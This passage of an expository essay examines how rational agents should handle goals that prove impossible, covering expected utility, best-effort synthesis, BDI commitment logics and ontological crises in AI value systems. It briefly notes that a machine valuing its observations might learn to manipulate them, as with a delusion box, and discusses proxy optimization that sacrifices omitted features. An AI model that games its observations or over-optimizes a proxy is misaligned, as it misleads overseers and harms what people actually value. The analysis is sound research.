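Let X be "the cargo reaches the far bank" and Y be "the cargo stays at home". If P(X) is zero, the right-hand side reduces to U(Y), so "far bank or home" is worth exactly as much as home, whether we assign the far bank a utility of 10, ten million or −3. We could not determine which figure is right from the agent's preferences among the things it thinks possible.

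Jeffrey's theory therefore leaves such propositions out of the agent's preferences. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved the theorem that supports the theory, thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they feel cannot occur. Savage's theory, by contrast, requires the agent to rank every way of pairing states of the world with outcomes, including an act that puts the cargo on the far bank in a state where there is no far bank.

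Savage's and Jeffrey's theories give the agent the same advice, because in both the impossible outcome adds nothing to the expected utility of any act. They differ over whether the agent still wants something it can't have. In Savage's theory, the far bank at the sea cliff is still worth 10. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent certain that there is no far bank has no preference about it. This differs from sour grapes, in which the agent would decide that the far bank was bad.

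An event with zero probability can also still be possible. A dart has to land somewhere, but in the usual mathematical model its chance of hitting any exact point is zero. Suppose a crane operator offers to move the cargo across for free if a dart hits the exact centre of a board, and to leave it at home otherwise. The agent can't lose by accepting and could gain, yet accepting and refusing both have an expected utility of 0. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms of expected utility conflict here with dominance, the principle of preferring an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better.

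### Strategies that no other strategy beats

Dominance can also guide an agent that has no probabilities. Computer scientists use it in synthesis, where a program receives a goal and a description of the environment, both in a formal logic, and constructs a strategy that achieves the goal however the environment behaves. If no such strategy exists, the usual program reports that the goal is unrealisable and stops. (The word is weaker here than in the rest of this account, since the goal may still be reachable with luck.)

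In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) have the program return a strategy anyway. One strategy *dominates* another if it achieves the goal in every environment where the other does, and *strictly dominates* it if it also succeeds in at least one environment where the other fails. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

Suppose a flood may have destroyed the bridge at the bend, the one upstream, both or neither, and the agent has no idea how likely each case is. Any bridge still standing is safe, and the agent can see that a bridge is gone in time to turn back.

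| Strategy | Both stand | Only the bend | Only upstream | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Try the bend, then go home | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Try upstream, then go home | succeeds | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Try the bend, then upstream | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

No strategy works in every column, so ordinary synthesis would return no strategy. Trying the bend and then going upstream strictly dominates the other three strategies, so it is the best-effort strategy.

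If there is daylight for only one attempt, that strategy is unavailable. Trying the bend and trying upstream each succeed in a case where the other fails, so neither dominates, and both are best-effort. The agent has no basis for choosing between them unless it learns more. If it hears that the flood washed away the bridge at the bend, the first two columns are ruled out and trying upstream strictly dominates.

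The method needs no closeness measure, a rule for measuring how far any state is from the goal. The table contains only successes and failures, so "best effort" here does not mean getting as near the goal as possible. A strategy that abandoned the cargo halfway across would get the same entry as one that never left home.

An agent following a best-effort strategy also has to keep responding to what happens. At any point, a strategy is winning if it will succeed in every environment that is still possible, pending if it will succeed in only some, and losing if it will succeed in none. Aminof and colleagues show that a strategy is best-effort exactly when, at every point it can lead to, no other strategy would have a better status. An agent that finds a sound bridge must therefore cross it.

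*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) uses this test to prove that a best-effort strategy always exists. The proof starts with any strategy, finds a point where the strategy does worse than it could, and replaces everything after that point with something better. Repeating these repairs converges on a best-effort strategy. Finding one has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis, hence the subtitle of Aminof and colleagues' paper, "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up".

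One reason to try anyway is that the agent's map may be too pessimistic. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) also notes that a description of the environment may include behaviour that never occurs in reality. A program that gives up because of such behaviour abandons a goal it could have reached. The method doesn't protect against the opposite error. If the agent's description leaves out the case where both bridges are gone, the agent will still go looking for them.

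Aminof and colleagues also show that it matters where the agent's assumptions go. In their example, the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO has to load boxes at a space port. If it stops while boxes are waiting, or hasn't finished when the ship leaves, the port will dismantle it. If it sees Luke Skywalker, it will be rescued two steps later. It can't guarantee its survival, but its best effort is to keep loading.

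Suppose we restate the droid's goal as "if the port follows its rules, I will be rescued". That sentence is also true if the port breaks its rules. Loading nothing at first now counts as a best effort, because we can imagine a port that would break its rules to spare an idle droid but follow them and dismantle a busy one. At the real port, an idle droid is certain to be destroyed. So an agent should use its map to decide which environments to consider, and should not state its goal so that a mistake in the map counts as success.

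Later research extends the method to goals with several parts. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) let a user list increasingly demanding objectives, such as cleaning a room, then both cleaning it and delivering a package. The strategy guarantees the most demanding objective it can and keeps harder ones open in case the environment makes them achievable. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes a search for the most valuable set of goals that an agent can guarantee together. Partial success counts in both papers because someone has listed the parts of the overall goal.

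If no environment allows success, every strategy fails everywhere and none dominates another. De Giacomo and colleagues say that the agent may then take any permitted action. All-or-nothing utility produces the same tie. If the agent gives every environment a nonzero probability, a strategy that strictly dominates another also has a higher chance of success. An agent that maximises all-or-nothing utility will therefore always choose a best-effort strategy, using its probabilities to decide between strategies when neither dominates the other.

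### Is it irrational to chase a long shot?

Best effort and all-or-nothing utility also share a tendency that looks irrational. Staying at home succeeds in no environment, so a strategy that succeeds in just one very unlikely environment strictly dominates it, however much the agent could lose. Both approaches would have the agent launch the glider if that were its only chance of reaching the goal.

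Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* raises a similar worry about expected value, that it seems fanatical to give up a sure thing of moderate value for an action that almost certainly won't work. In the technical sense, fanaticism is the view that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure gain. In one of Kosonen's examples, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If a person's utilities have no upper limit, the stranger can always promise enough to make paying the better bet.

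All-or-nothing utility is not fanatical in this sense, because it never rises above 1. If the agent assigned a utility of even 0.01 to having the cargo safe at home, it would not launch the glider for a two-in-a-billion chance of success. It launches because it assigns zero utility to every outcome short of the goal. The natural reply to the objection is therefore that the fault lies in the utility function rather than in expected utility, since hardly anyone who wants cargo on the far bank is indifferent between having it at home and having it smashed on a ledge.

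The same calculation applies to the gambler. Bold play at roulette turns $1,000 into about $819 on average, so the gambler pays an average of about $181 for an 8.2 per cent chance of reaching the target. If the gambler otherwise values every dollar equally, bold play beats keeping the $1,000 only when reaching the target is worth more than about $2,200 on top of the money itself. A gambler who wants $10,000 for a holiday should probably go home, but one who will die without a $10,000 operation in the morning should play, and few people would call that irrational.

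The reply doesn't cover every long shot. With the ledge at −5, the original gorge agent would also choose the glider if it rated the far bank above about five billion. Its utility function ranks the fallbacks sensibly, but it chooses the glider because it values the goal so highly. Kosonen examines two remedies for cases like this, limiting utilities and ignoring very small probabilities. Ignoring small probabilities can lead an agent to accept, one by one, a series of trades that together guarantee a loss.

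Neither remedy would help the agent with all-or-nothing utility. Its utilities already have a limit, and if it treated two chances in a billion as zero, all its actions would be tied again.

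## The view that the goal should be given up

An agent that launches its cargo on a glider still sees some chance of getting it to the far bank. Philosophers since Aristotle have held that an agent that sees no chance of reaching its goal may still wish for it but should stop pursuing it. On this view, the agent at the gorge should drop its plan to get the cargo across, even if it still wishes the cargo were there.

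### Wishing and choosing

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that it makes sense to wish for something impossible, such as immortality, but that anyone who claimed to have chosen it would seem silly. People also wish for things they can't bring about themselves, such as a particular athlete's victory. Aristotle defines choice as a deliberate desire for things in our own power. People deliberate by starting from an end and working back through the means to something they can do. If they find that a step is impossible, for instance because it needs money they can't get, they abandon the search.

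At the gorge, the agent reasons backward from its goal of getting the cargo to the far bank, concludes that it needs a bridge, and finds that there isn't one. If it finds no other means, it has nothing to choose. It can still wish the cargo were across, as Savage's version of decision theory allows.

David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains a different argument for a similar conclusion. Hume thought that reason alone could never oppose a passion, by which he meant any desire or emotion. A passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false judgement, such as that something exists when it doesn't or that an action will produce a desired result when it won't, and even then the fault lies in the judgement. Once the person sees the mistake, the passion goes away without resistance. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent will stop longing for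 it when they learn that it doesn't, and someone who wants to do something only for its effect will become indifferent to it when they learn it won't have that effect.

The sea cliff is an example of the first kind of mistake, since the agent wanted to reach a far bank that does not exist. The collapsed bridge at the bend is an example of the second, since an agent that learns of the collapse no longer wants to go there. The gorge with no crossing does not fully fit either kind. Its far bank exists and is as good a place for the cargo as the agent thought, but there is no way to get the cargo there. Hume's argument gives the agent a reason to lose interest in every route across, but no reason to stop wanting the cargo on the other side.

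Even at the sea cliff, the desire may not vanish as easily as the longing for the fruit. Taste was the only reason for wanting the fruit, so correcting the belief about its taste removed that reason. But an alchemist who accepts that the philosopher's stone does not exist may still think it would be a fine thing to have. Aristotle would call this a wish and see nothing wrong with it.

### Intending and trying

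The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a practical reason to keep the wish but not the intention. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a survey of formal theories of belief, desire and intention, summarises his argument. A desire may influence what a person does, whereas an intention controls it. People have too little time to work out the best action at every moment, so they settle some questions in advance and leave them settled. An intention rules out some options and creates further things to plan. Someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam for a lecture has no reason to study the train timetable, but does need to plan a route.

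Bratman requires a person's intentions to fit together. Other things being equal, the person should be able to carry out all of them in a world where their beliefs are true. An agent that intends to get its cargo across the gorge but believes that nobody can violates this requirement. It would also plan poorly. It might hire porters to wait on the far bank, or turn away a buyer who wants the cargo at home because selling it there would conflict with taking it across.

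A stricter rule would forbid the agent even to try for things that it believes can't all happen. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes a case where following that rule would be a mistake. A person plays two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile towards a target in each. Hitting either target ends both games, and if both missiles are about to hit at the same time, the games shut down before either does. The player knows these rules, and so knows that they can't hit both targets, but plays both games because this improves their chance of hitting one.

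Suppose playing one game gives a 30 per cent chance of a hit, and dividing attention between two games reduces the chance to 25 per cent for each target. Since the player can't hit both targets, playing both games gives a 50 per cent chance of hitting one of them. A person who refused to aim at both would reduce their chance of a hit by 20 percentage points.

Now suppose the player hits the first target through skill, and so hits it intentionally. If doing something intentionally always required intending to do it, they would have intended to hit the first target and, by the same reasoning, the second. Their intentions would conflict with their belief that they can't hit both, which would make them irrational, but they are playing sensibly. Bratman concludes that they tried to hit each target without intending to hit that target in particular.

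Some philosophers conclude instead that a rational person can intend both hits and that the consistency requirement is too strong. Both sides agree that aiming at both targets is sensible, and this matters more for an agent at the gorge than their disagreement does. If the agent strongly suspects that there is no crossing, it can stop planning around one and still spend an afternoon looking, and it need not turn away the buyer in the meantime. The player could have hit either target, but an agent that is certain there is no crossing has no reason to intend one or try for one.

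### Formal rules for dropping a goal

Computer scientists who wanted software agents to keep their goals for long enough, but not forever, turned these ideas into logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), build the concept of intention from beliefs and preferences. In the simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, there are three steps:

1. An agent has an *achievement goal* that φ if it prefers that φ will eventually be true and believes that φ is false now.
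2. It has a *persistent goal* that φ if it has the achievement goal and will keep it until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
3. It *intends* φ if it has the persistent goal and believes it can achieve φ by an action of its own.

The second step can also be written as a formula:

PGoal(φ) = AGoal(φ) and [AGoal(φ) until (Bel(φ) or Bel(never φ))]

Here Bel(φ) means that the agent believes φ. Let φ be "the cargo is on the far bank". While the agent believes there is a bridge at the bend, it has all three attitudes. If it finds that bridge gone but knows of another upstream, it changes its route and keeps the goal. If it becomes convinced that the cargo will never get across, it drops the goal.

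In this logic the agent has to select the futures it prefers from those it believes possible. Once it believes that the cargo will never cross, none of those futures has the cargo on the far bank, so it can't keep the goal. The "until" condition therefore matters mainly before that point, when it prevents the agent from dropping the goal too soon.

The same restriction has the odd result that an agent prefers whatever it believes to be inevitable, because the inevitable is true in every future it considers possible, including those it prefers. An agent that is sure its cargo will stay at home forever therefore counts as preferring that it stay there. This looks like sour grapes, although "prefers" here means little more than "takes as given when choosing". Cohen and Levesque's logic can't separately represent a desire that the agent believes nothing will satisfy, such as Aristotle's example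 of a wish for immortality.

Their original definition also lets an agent drop a persistent goal for some other specified reason. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the dormitory wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student hasn't climbed the wall and still could, but no longer has a reason to. Without this exception, the gorge agent would keep trying to carry its cargo across even after the buyer had come over from the far side and paid for it.

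Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude instead of defining it. They do allow for impossible desires. An agent's desires may conflict with one another, while its goals are desires it has chosen, which must be consistent and which it must believe it can achieve. They then describe three kinds of commitment:

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded.
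- A *single-minded* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer believes that success is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has success as a goal.

Applied as stated to the gorge, and leaving out Cohen and Levesque's exception, the rules have these results:

| The agent's situation | Persistent goal | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
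|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows of a sound bridge upstream | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| It is unsure whether any crossing exists | keeps | keeps | gives up | gives up |
| It is certain that there is no crossing | gives up | keeps | gives up | gives up |
| The bridge is sound, but it no longer wants the cargo across | keeps | keeps | keeps | gives up |

The second row depends on a small difference in wording. An agent drops a persistent goal when it believes that success will never come, but it drops a single-minded intention when it stops believing that success is possible. In both logics, an agent believes something only if it is true in every scenario the agent has not ruled out. An agent that is 99 per cent confident that there is no crossing keeps a persistent goal, because it has not ruled a crossing out. It drops a single-minded intention, because most of its scenarios have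 no crossing and so it doesn't believe that one is possible.

An agent that was 99 per cent confident that there *is* a crossing would also have to give up the goal, since one scenario without a crossing is enough to defeat the belief. That is far too timid. An agent could avoid this by ignoring scenarios below some probability, but neither logic includes probabilities, so neither can specify the cut-off.

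Blind commitment to an unreachable goal leads to a worse result, because the agent comes to believe falsely that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent holds an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by coming to believe that it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. If the agent is trying to get cargo across a gorge with no crossing, it will end up convinced that the cargo is on the far bank.

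Rao and Georgeff also prove that under any of the three kinds of commitment, an agent whose beliefs are always true will achieve what it intends. Until it succeeds, the single-minded agent must also keep believing that success is possible, and the open-minded agent must keep success as a goal. They admit that real agents would find it hard to have only true beliefs about whether their intentions will succeed, and an agent with a mistaken map already fails to meet that condition.

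### How often to reconsider

All of these rules depend on the agent's current beliefs, and checking whether a goal is still possible takes time that the agent could spend pursuing it. In the early 1990s, researchers measured this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated environment that Pollack and Ringuette (1990) presented in *Introducing the Tileworld*. A robot earns points by filling holes in a grid while the environment changes unpredictably. A hole may disappear before the robot reaches it, making the goal of filling it impossible.

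In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and measured the share of available points each agent earned. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. In a fast-changing world, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a plan had failed or a better target had appeared.

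Suppose making a plan and taking a step each take one unit of time, and a hole is ten steps away. A bold agent that plans once arrives after 11 units, and a cautious agent that plans before each step arrives after 20. But if the hole disappears after the second step, the bold agent walks eight more steps for nothing, while the cautious agent changes course before its third.

An agent should therefore reconsider more readily where goals more often become impossible. A carrier should ask every day about a ford in the flood season, but need not ask about a stone bridge that has stood for a century. A bold agent could also avoid most of the wasted steps by checking only whether its target still exists, which is usually much quicker than making a new plan.

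### After giving up

When a hole disappears in Tileworld, the robot can go to another one, using the points to judge which holes are worth most. The gorge agent can choose only between home and the ledge, and a rule about when to drop an intention doesn't rank them. The agent needs some other preference to rank them, and with all-or-nothing utility it has none.

Often the lost goal was a means to something else, and the agent can fall back on that larger purpose. If it wanted to get the cargo across in order to sell it, it can look for a buyer on its own side. Aristotle makes a similar distinction when he says that we wish to be healthy but choose the acts that will make us healthy. When one of those acts turns out to be impossible, the wish for health can still guide our next choice.

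When an agent can't reach an everyday goal, it can usually find another way to serve the larger purpose behind it. An alchemist who wanted gold to get rich, for example, can go into trade. But an alchemist who wanted the philosopher's stone for its own sake has no such purpose, and can only drop the goal or repair it by replacing the stone with something real.

A more serious problem is that the agent may be wrong to believe the goal is impossible, as when it finds the bridge at the bend gone and overlooks the intact one upstream. Every rule except blind commitment then lets it give up and take the cargo home. Once there, it encounters nothing that would correct its mistake, whereas an agent that wrongly believes a bridge exists will usually find out when it tries to cross.

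A defender of the view could reply that the agent has given up only the intention. It still wishes the cargo were across, so it can form the intention again if it hears of the other bridge. But somebody would have to tell it, because an agent that is sure there is no bridge has no reason to look for one.

Expected utility gives better guidance here, provided that the agent does not round a small chance down to zero. Suppose the walk upstream lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, and the agent can still bring the cargo home safely if it finds nothing. A successful crossing is worth 10, so the walk is worth making if the chance of success is above 5 per cent. The agent originally put that chance at 10 per cent. Unless it has since learned something about the upstream route, the missing bridge at the bend is a reason to look upstream before giving up.

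## The view that the goal should be translated into the corrected map

On this view, an agent that learns it was wrong about what the world contains should restate its goal in terms of the corrected picture and keep pursuing it. For example, an alchemist who wanted the philosopher's stone for its own sake can ask whether anything in the corrected picture plays the role the stone played in the old one and, if so, pursue that instead.

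The view is most attractive in an ontological crisis, when an agent has replaced its whole ontology and its goal is no longer well defined. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of a machine that uses only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The machine defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, and its new model may not include them. The machine can no longer work out how well it is meeting its goal, even though the region has not changed.

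A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the machine observes, since the possible observations stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because a machine's builders want it to change the world, and its observations are only a stand-in that the machine might learn to manipulate, as an agent with a delusion box would. De Blanc instead looks for a systematic way to translate the goal.

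### Two models of a corridor

De Blanc's method applies to *finite state models*, which have a fixed number of states that the agent can't see directly. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation, with probabilities that depend on the new state. A table of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action x and a single table of observation probabilities A describe the model completely. The possible actions and observations depend on the agent's body, so they stay the same when the model changes.

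Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent has a utility function U for the states of O₀ and needs one for the states of O₁. De Blanc proposes a function φ that translates each new state into old ones. The translation can be uncertain, so φ gives each new state s a probability of corresponding to each old state t, and the utility of s is an average:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

The translation φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are identical apart from their labels, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to an exact match.

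To find such a translation, de Blanc adds a second function, φ⁻¹, which translates old states into new ones and need not be an exact inverse of φ. The agent should then be able to use either model in place of the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, it can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. It can do the same in the other direction. Translated states should also produce the same observations. The agent picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total mismatch:

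Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscripts show which model a table belongs to, and products such as φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ are read from right to left. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two agree and infinite when the approximation gives zero probability to something the original allows.

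In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other squares have 0. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. Its runs got stuck at several different answers, and the best of ten gave the translation below. The last column shows the result if the agent's goal had been the third square from the left.

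| New square | Old square it translates to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The other goal was square 3 in the old model, which was both third from the left and second from the right, and the translation keeps only the second description. If the agent wanted that square because a lamp hangs three paces from the left-hand door, the method will send it to the wrong place, because the structure of the two models doesn't include the agent's reasons for its goal.

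De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle, where new square 3 comes back as itself only about 28 per cent of the time.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method doesn't yet cover agents that gain new senses or limbs, models that divide time differently, or models with continuous quantities. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remained open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen a divergence that changes when its two arguments are swapped. This matters less than it seems, because the formula compares the models in both directions,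 so swapping old and new doesn't change the total.

### An old state with no counterpart

Every square of the shorter corridor resembles some square of the longer one. The goal is harder to translate in the sea cliff case, because the far bank exists only on the old map.

Suppose the agent can set out with its cargo or wait, and can see only whether the cargo is still at home. On the old map, setting out takes the cargo to the far bank with probability 0.95 and to the ledge with probability 0.05. On the new map, setting out always leaves the cargo on the ledge. On both maps, cargo that has left home stays where it lands.

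Home translates to home. The new ledge ought to translate entirely to the old ledge, but de Blanc's formula rules that out. On the old map, the cargo can reach the far bank. If no new state translates to the far bank, the new model gives that event a probability of zero, and the mismatch is infinite. The formula minimizes the mismatch by translating the new ledge as the far bank with probability 0.59 and as the old ledge with probability 0.41. The ledge is then worth 0.59 × 10 + 0.41 × (−5) = 3.85, while home is worth 0, so the agent pushes its cargo off the cliff.

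Dropping the requirement that the new model reproduce the old one's predictions would not help, because every way of dividing up the ledge would then fit equally well. If the agent could recognise the far bank by sight, the mismatch would be infinite for every translation, so the method could not choose between them. The method therefore suits a map that describes real places badly, but it doesn't let an agent conclude that a place on its old map never existed.

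### Agents that keep one ontology for life

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, a critic objected that a standard expected-utility agent would never face an ontological crisis. Such an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to the same list of possible worlds, and learning changes only the probabilities. If it sees something strange, it either becomes more and more confused or finds an explanation in its original terms. Its utility function still applies either way, although it may no longer match what the designers had in mind.

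That is a fair description of such an agent, but someone still has to translate the goal. If the list includes both a four-square and a five-square corridor, the designer must decide in advance what every square in each is worth. For practical use, De Blanc similarly suggests that the programmer write a utility function for one ontology and a procedure for extending it to many others before switching the agent on.

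If the agent's list of possible worlds leaves out the true one, the agent has to explain the evidence away, and it avoids the crisis only because it never corrects its mistake. For example, if every world on the list has a far bank, the agent will take an empty horizon for thick mist and keep looking for a way across.

### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, starts from what a person valued before the discovery instead of comparing the predictions of two models. In his article *Rescuing the utility function*, on the explanatory website Arbital, he imagines people who value warmth in the outside world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because heat is not a basic ingredient of physics, or they could reason that warm water is as warm as it ever was and that they now know what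 its warmth consists of. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. He argues that if X turns out to be made of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

This is advice about what to value, and Yudkowsky grants that consistency alone can't settle that. Someone who is confused about heat could end up valuing it as a motion of particles, or could stop caring about warmth altogether. Both outcomes are stable, since neither sort of person would want to become the other. The argument for the first, meant for someone who hasn't yet decided, is that it would not be sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. An agent with all-or-nothing utility and an unreachable goal already assigns zero utility to every outcome it can reach.

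Translation is less simple for people who had always valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chilli pepper as one thing, since they would have to decide whether both still counted. The difficulty is more serious when people have built their values on a false theory. Suppose they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and came to value the fluid. If they looked for the nearest real thing to caloric, they might end up valuing electricity. Yudkowsky would have them instead translate the simple liking for warmth they had before the mistake.

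The same advice applies to someone who thought that "good" meant "commanded by God" and then stopped believing in God. That person could look for the most godlike thing available and obey it. Yudkowsky expects that most people would rather go back to the moral feelings they had before they adopted the theory.

Going back in this way resembles falling back on a larger purpose, but it can also help someone who had no further purpose. Perhaps the alchemist loved the stone because they delighted in the thought of one substance turning into another. Chemistry offers many such changes, so the alchemist need not search for the object that most resembles the stone.

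It is less clear how far back a person should go. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that property is made of atoms, some of which her body exchanges with the air at every breath. No factual mistake led her to her theory, so she can probably carry the whole theory over. But many people came to believe in equal rights partly because they believed that God created all souls equal, which Yudkowsky counts as a mistake of fact. If they discarded everything they had reached through a mistake, they would lose some of the values they are proudest of. Yudkowsky leaves open which moral theories a person should keep.

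### Do people translate their goals?

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) doubts that people know how to translate their values. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house using a model of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours, which the new model doesn't provide, so the robot crashes.

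According to Wei Dai, people's models resemble the robot's, with the self, other people and inert matter as their basic categories. But when people learn physics, they keep these categories and their values, and use the new formulas only where they help with predictions. They never have to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. Wei Dai doubts that this can continue if people someday copy or merge their minds, since the everyday categories would no longer determine who is who.

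A full translation might not exist. Many people would reject one that seemed arbitrary, and evolution may have put human categories together too haphazardly for any principled translation to work. A commenter thought instead that too many translations would work, because a great many utility functions over particles would send the robot after the same coins. But this doesn't answer Wei Dai, since somebody would still have to choose among them, and the choice might well be arbitrary.

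Another commenter proposed a way to judge the value of every state of the world. The world produces a person's map, and the map leads to a judgement of value, so the two steps can be joined. But this method also carries over the map's errors. A pizza on the highway would count as delivered, because it was delivered according to the drone's map.

LessWrong's wiki gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai considers it a mild one at most, because a believer who loses faith keeps the same categories and only changes the number of gods to zero. A commenter pointed out that the effect on choices could still be large. Someone who put avoiding God's displeasure before everything else could ignore their other values in practice, but without God their choices would depend entirely on those values, just as a small second term in a utility function determines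 the choice once the main goal is impossible. Another commenter thought it much harder to deal with learning that something is unreal, like caloric, than learning that it is merely not fundamental, like warmth.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post about the goals of very intelligent machines, argues that competition favours minds whose goals involve becoming more intelligent. It also suggests that a machine probably wouldn't keep a simple goal, such as making paper clips, through enormous changes in its ontology. One reader replied that people easily keep their goals through such changes, since physics students don't change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics. Another reader thought it depended on the change. Losing faith in an all-good creator or adopting a new view of what a self is can alter a person's goals, but learning that solid objects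 consist of interacting forces probably won't.

A defender of the post then asked whether a physics course makes students orders of magnitude more intelligent. The first reader replied that if people's goals change only after a huge gain in intelligence, the cause might be the gain and not the new ontology.

The students show that a person can learn a new ontology without a crisis. But if Wei Dai is right, they keep their everyday map for everyday choices and use quantum mechanics alongside it, so they never translate anything. An agent trying to reach a far bank that doesn't exist can't do the same, because its everyday map is the one that was wrong.

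### Concepts that have to carry over

People can still talk about warmth after they learn about particles because warmth corresponds to something in any good account of the particles. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Once Alice knows the value of her variable, learning about X₁ doesn't help her predict X₂, and the same is true for Bob and his. Alice wants to be sure that Bob could calculate the value of her variable from his, whichever such variable he uses.

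Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure exactly when her variable meets one further condition, that its value can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Temperature is at least approximately a natural latent for two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measuring either portion gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion reveals nothing more about the other.

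The proof first assumes that anyone can calculate Alice's variable from either part alone. Its value is then something the parts have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so if Alice's variable has to follow from whatever he chooses, it must follow from each part alone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* notes that Alice's variable must also account for what the parts share, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which anyone can calculate but which gives no information about the parts.

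The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the procedure. The two results usually agree, so someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

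If the temperature-controlling machine's classical and quantum models agree about two portions of the gas, and the quantum model fully explains what those portions have in common, then something in the quantum model must determine the temperature. The machine's goal therefore still has a counterpart in the quantum model. The same argument doesn't guarantee a counterpart for a goal about the path of one particular atom.

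The guarantee doesn't extend to the sea cliff, where the old and new maps make different predictions about the cargo. Many pairs of things also have no natural latent between them. Eisenstat's newer theory, condensation, aims at a similar result. According to *Elementary Condensation*, the theory's claim is that any two agents who divide the same data into concepts well enough will agree on what the concepts are. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that this theory also assumes the agents already agree on something, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

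### What a translation leaves out

A translated goal rarely captures everything in the original. According to legend, the philosopher's stone could prolong life as well as make gold, so an alchemist who translates "the stone" as "gold" leaves out long life. Whether this omission matters depends on what the alchemist gives up to get more gold.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies when maximising a proxy does harm, where a proxy is a simplified utility function that leaves out some of the features that matter. It uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which each feature has a lowest possible level and limited resources force the agent to trade features off against each other. In this model, an agent that fully maximises the proxy leaves every omitted feature at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase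 a feature that the proxy counts.

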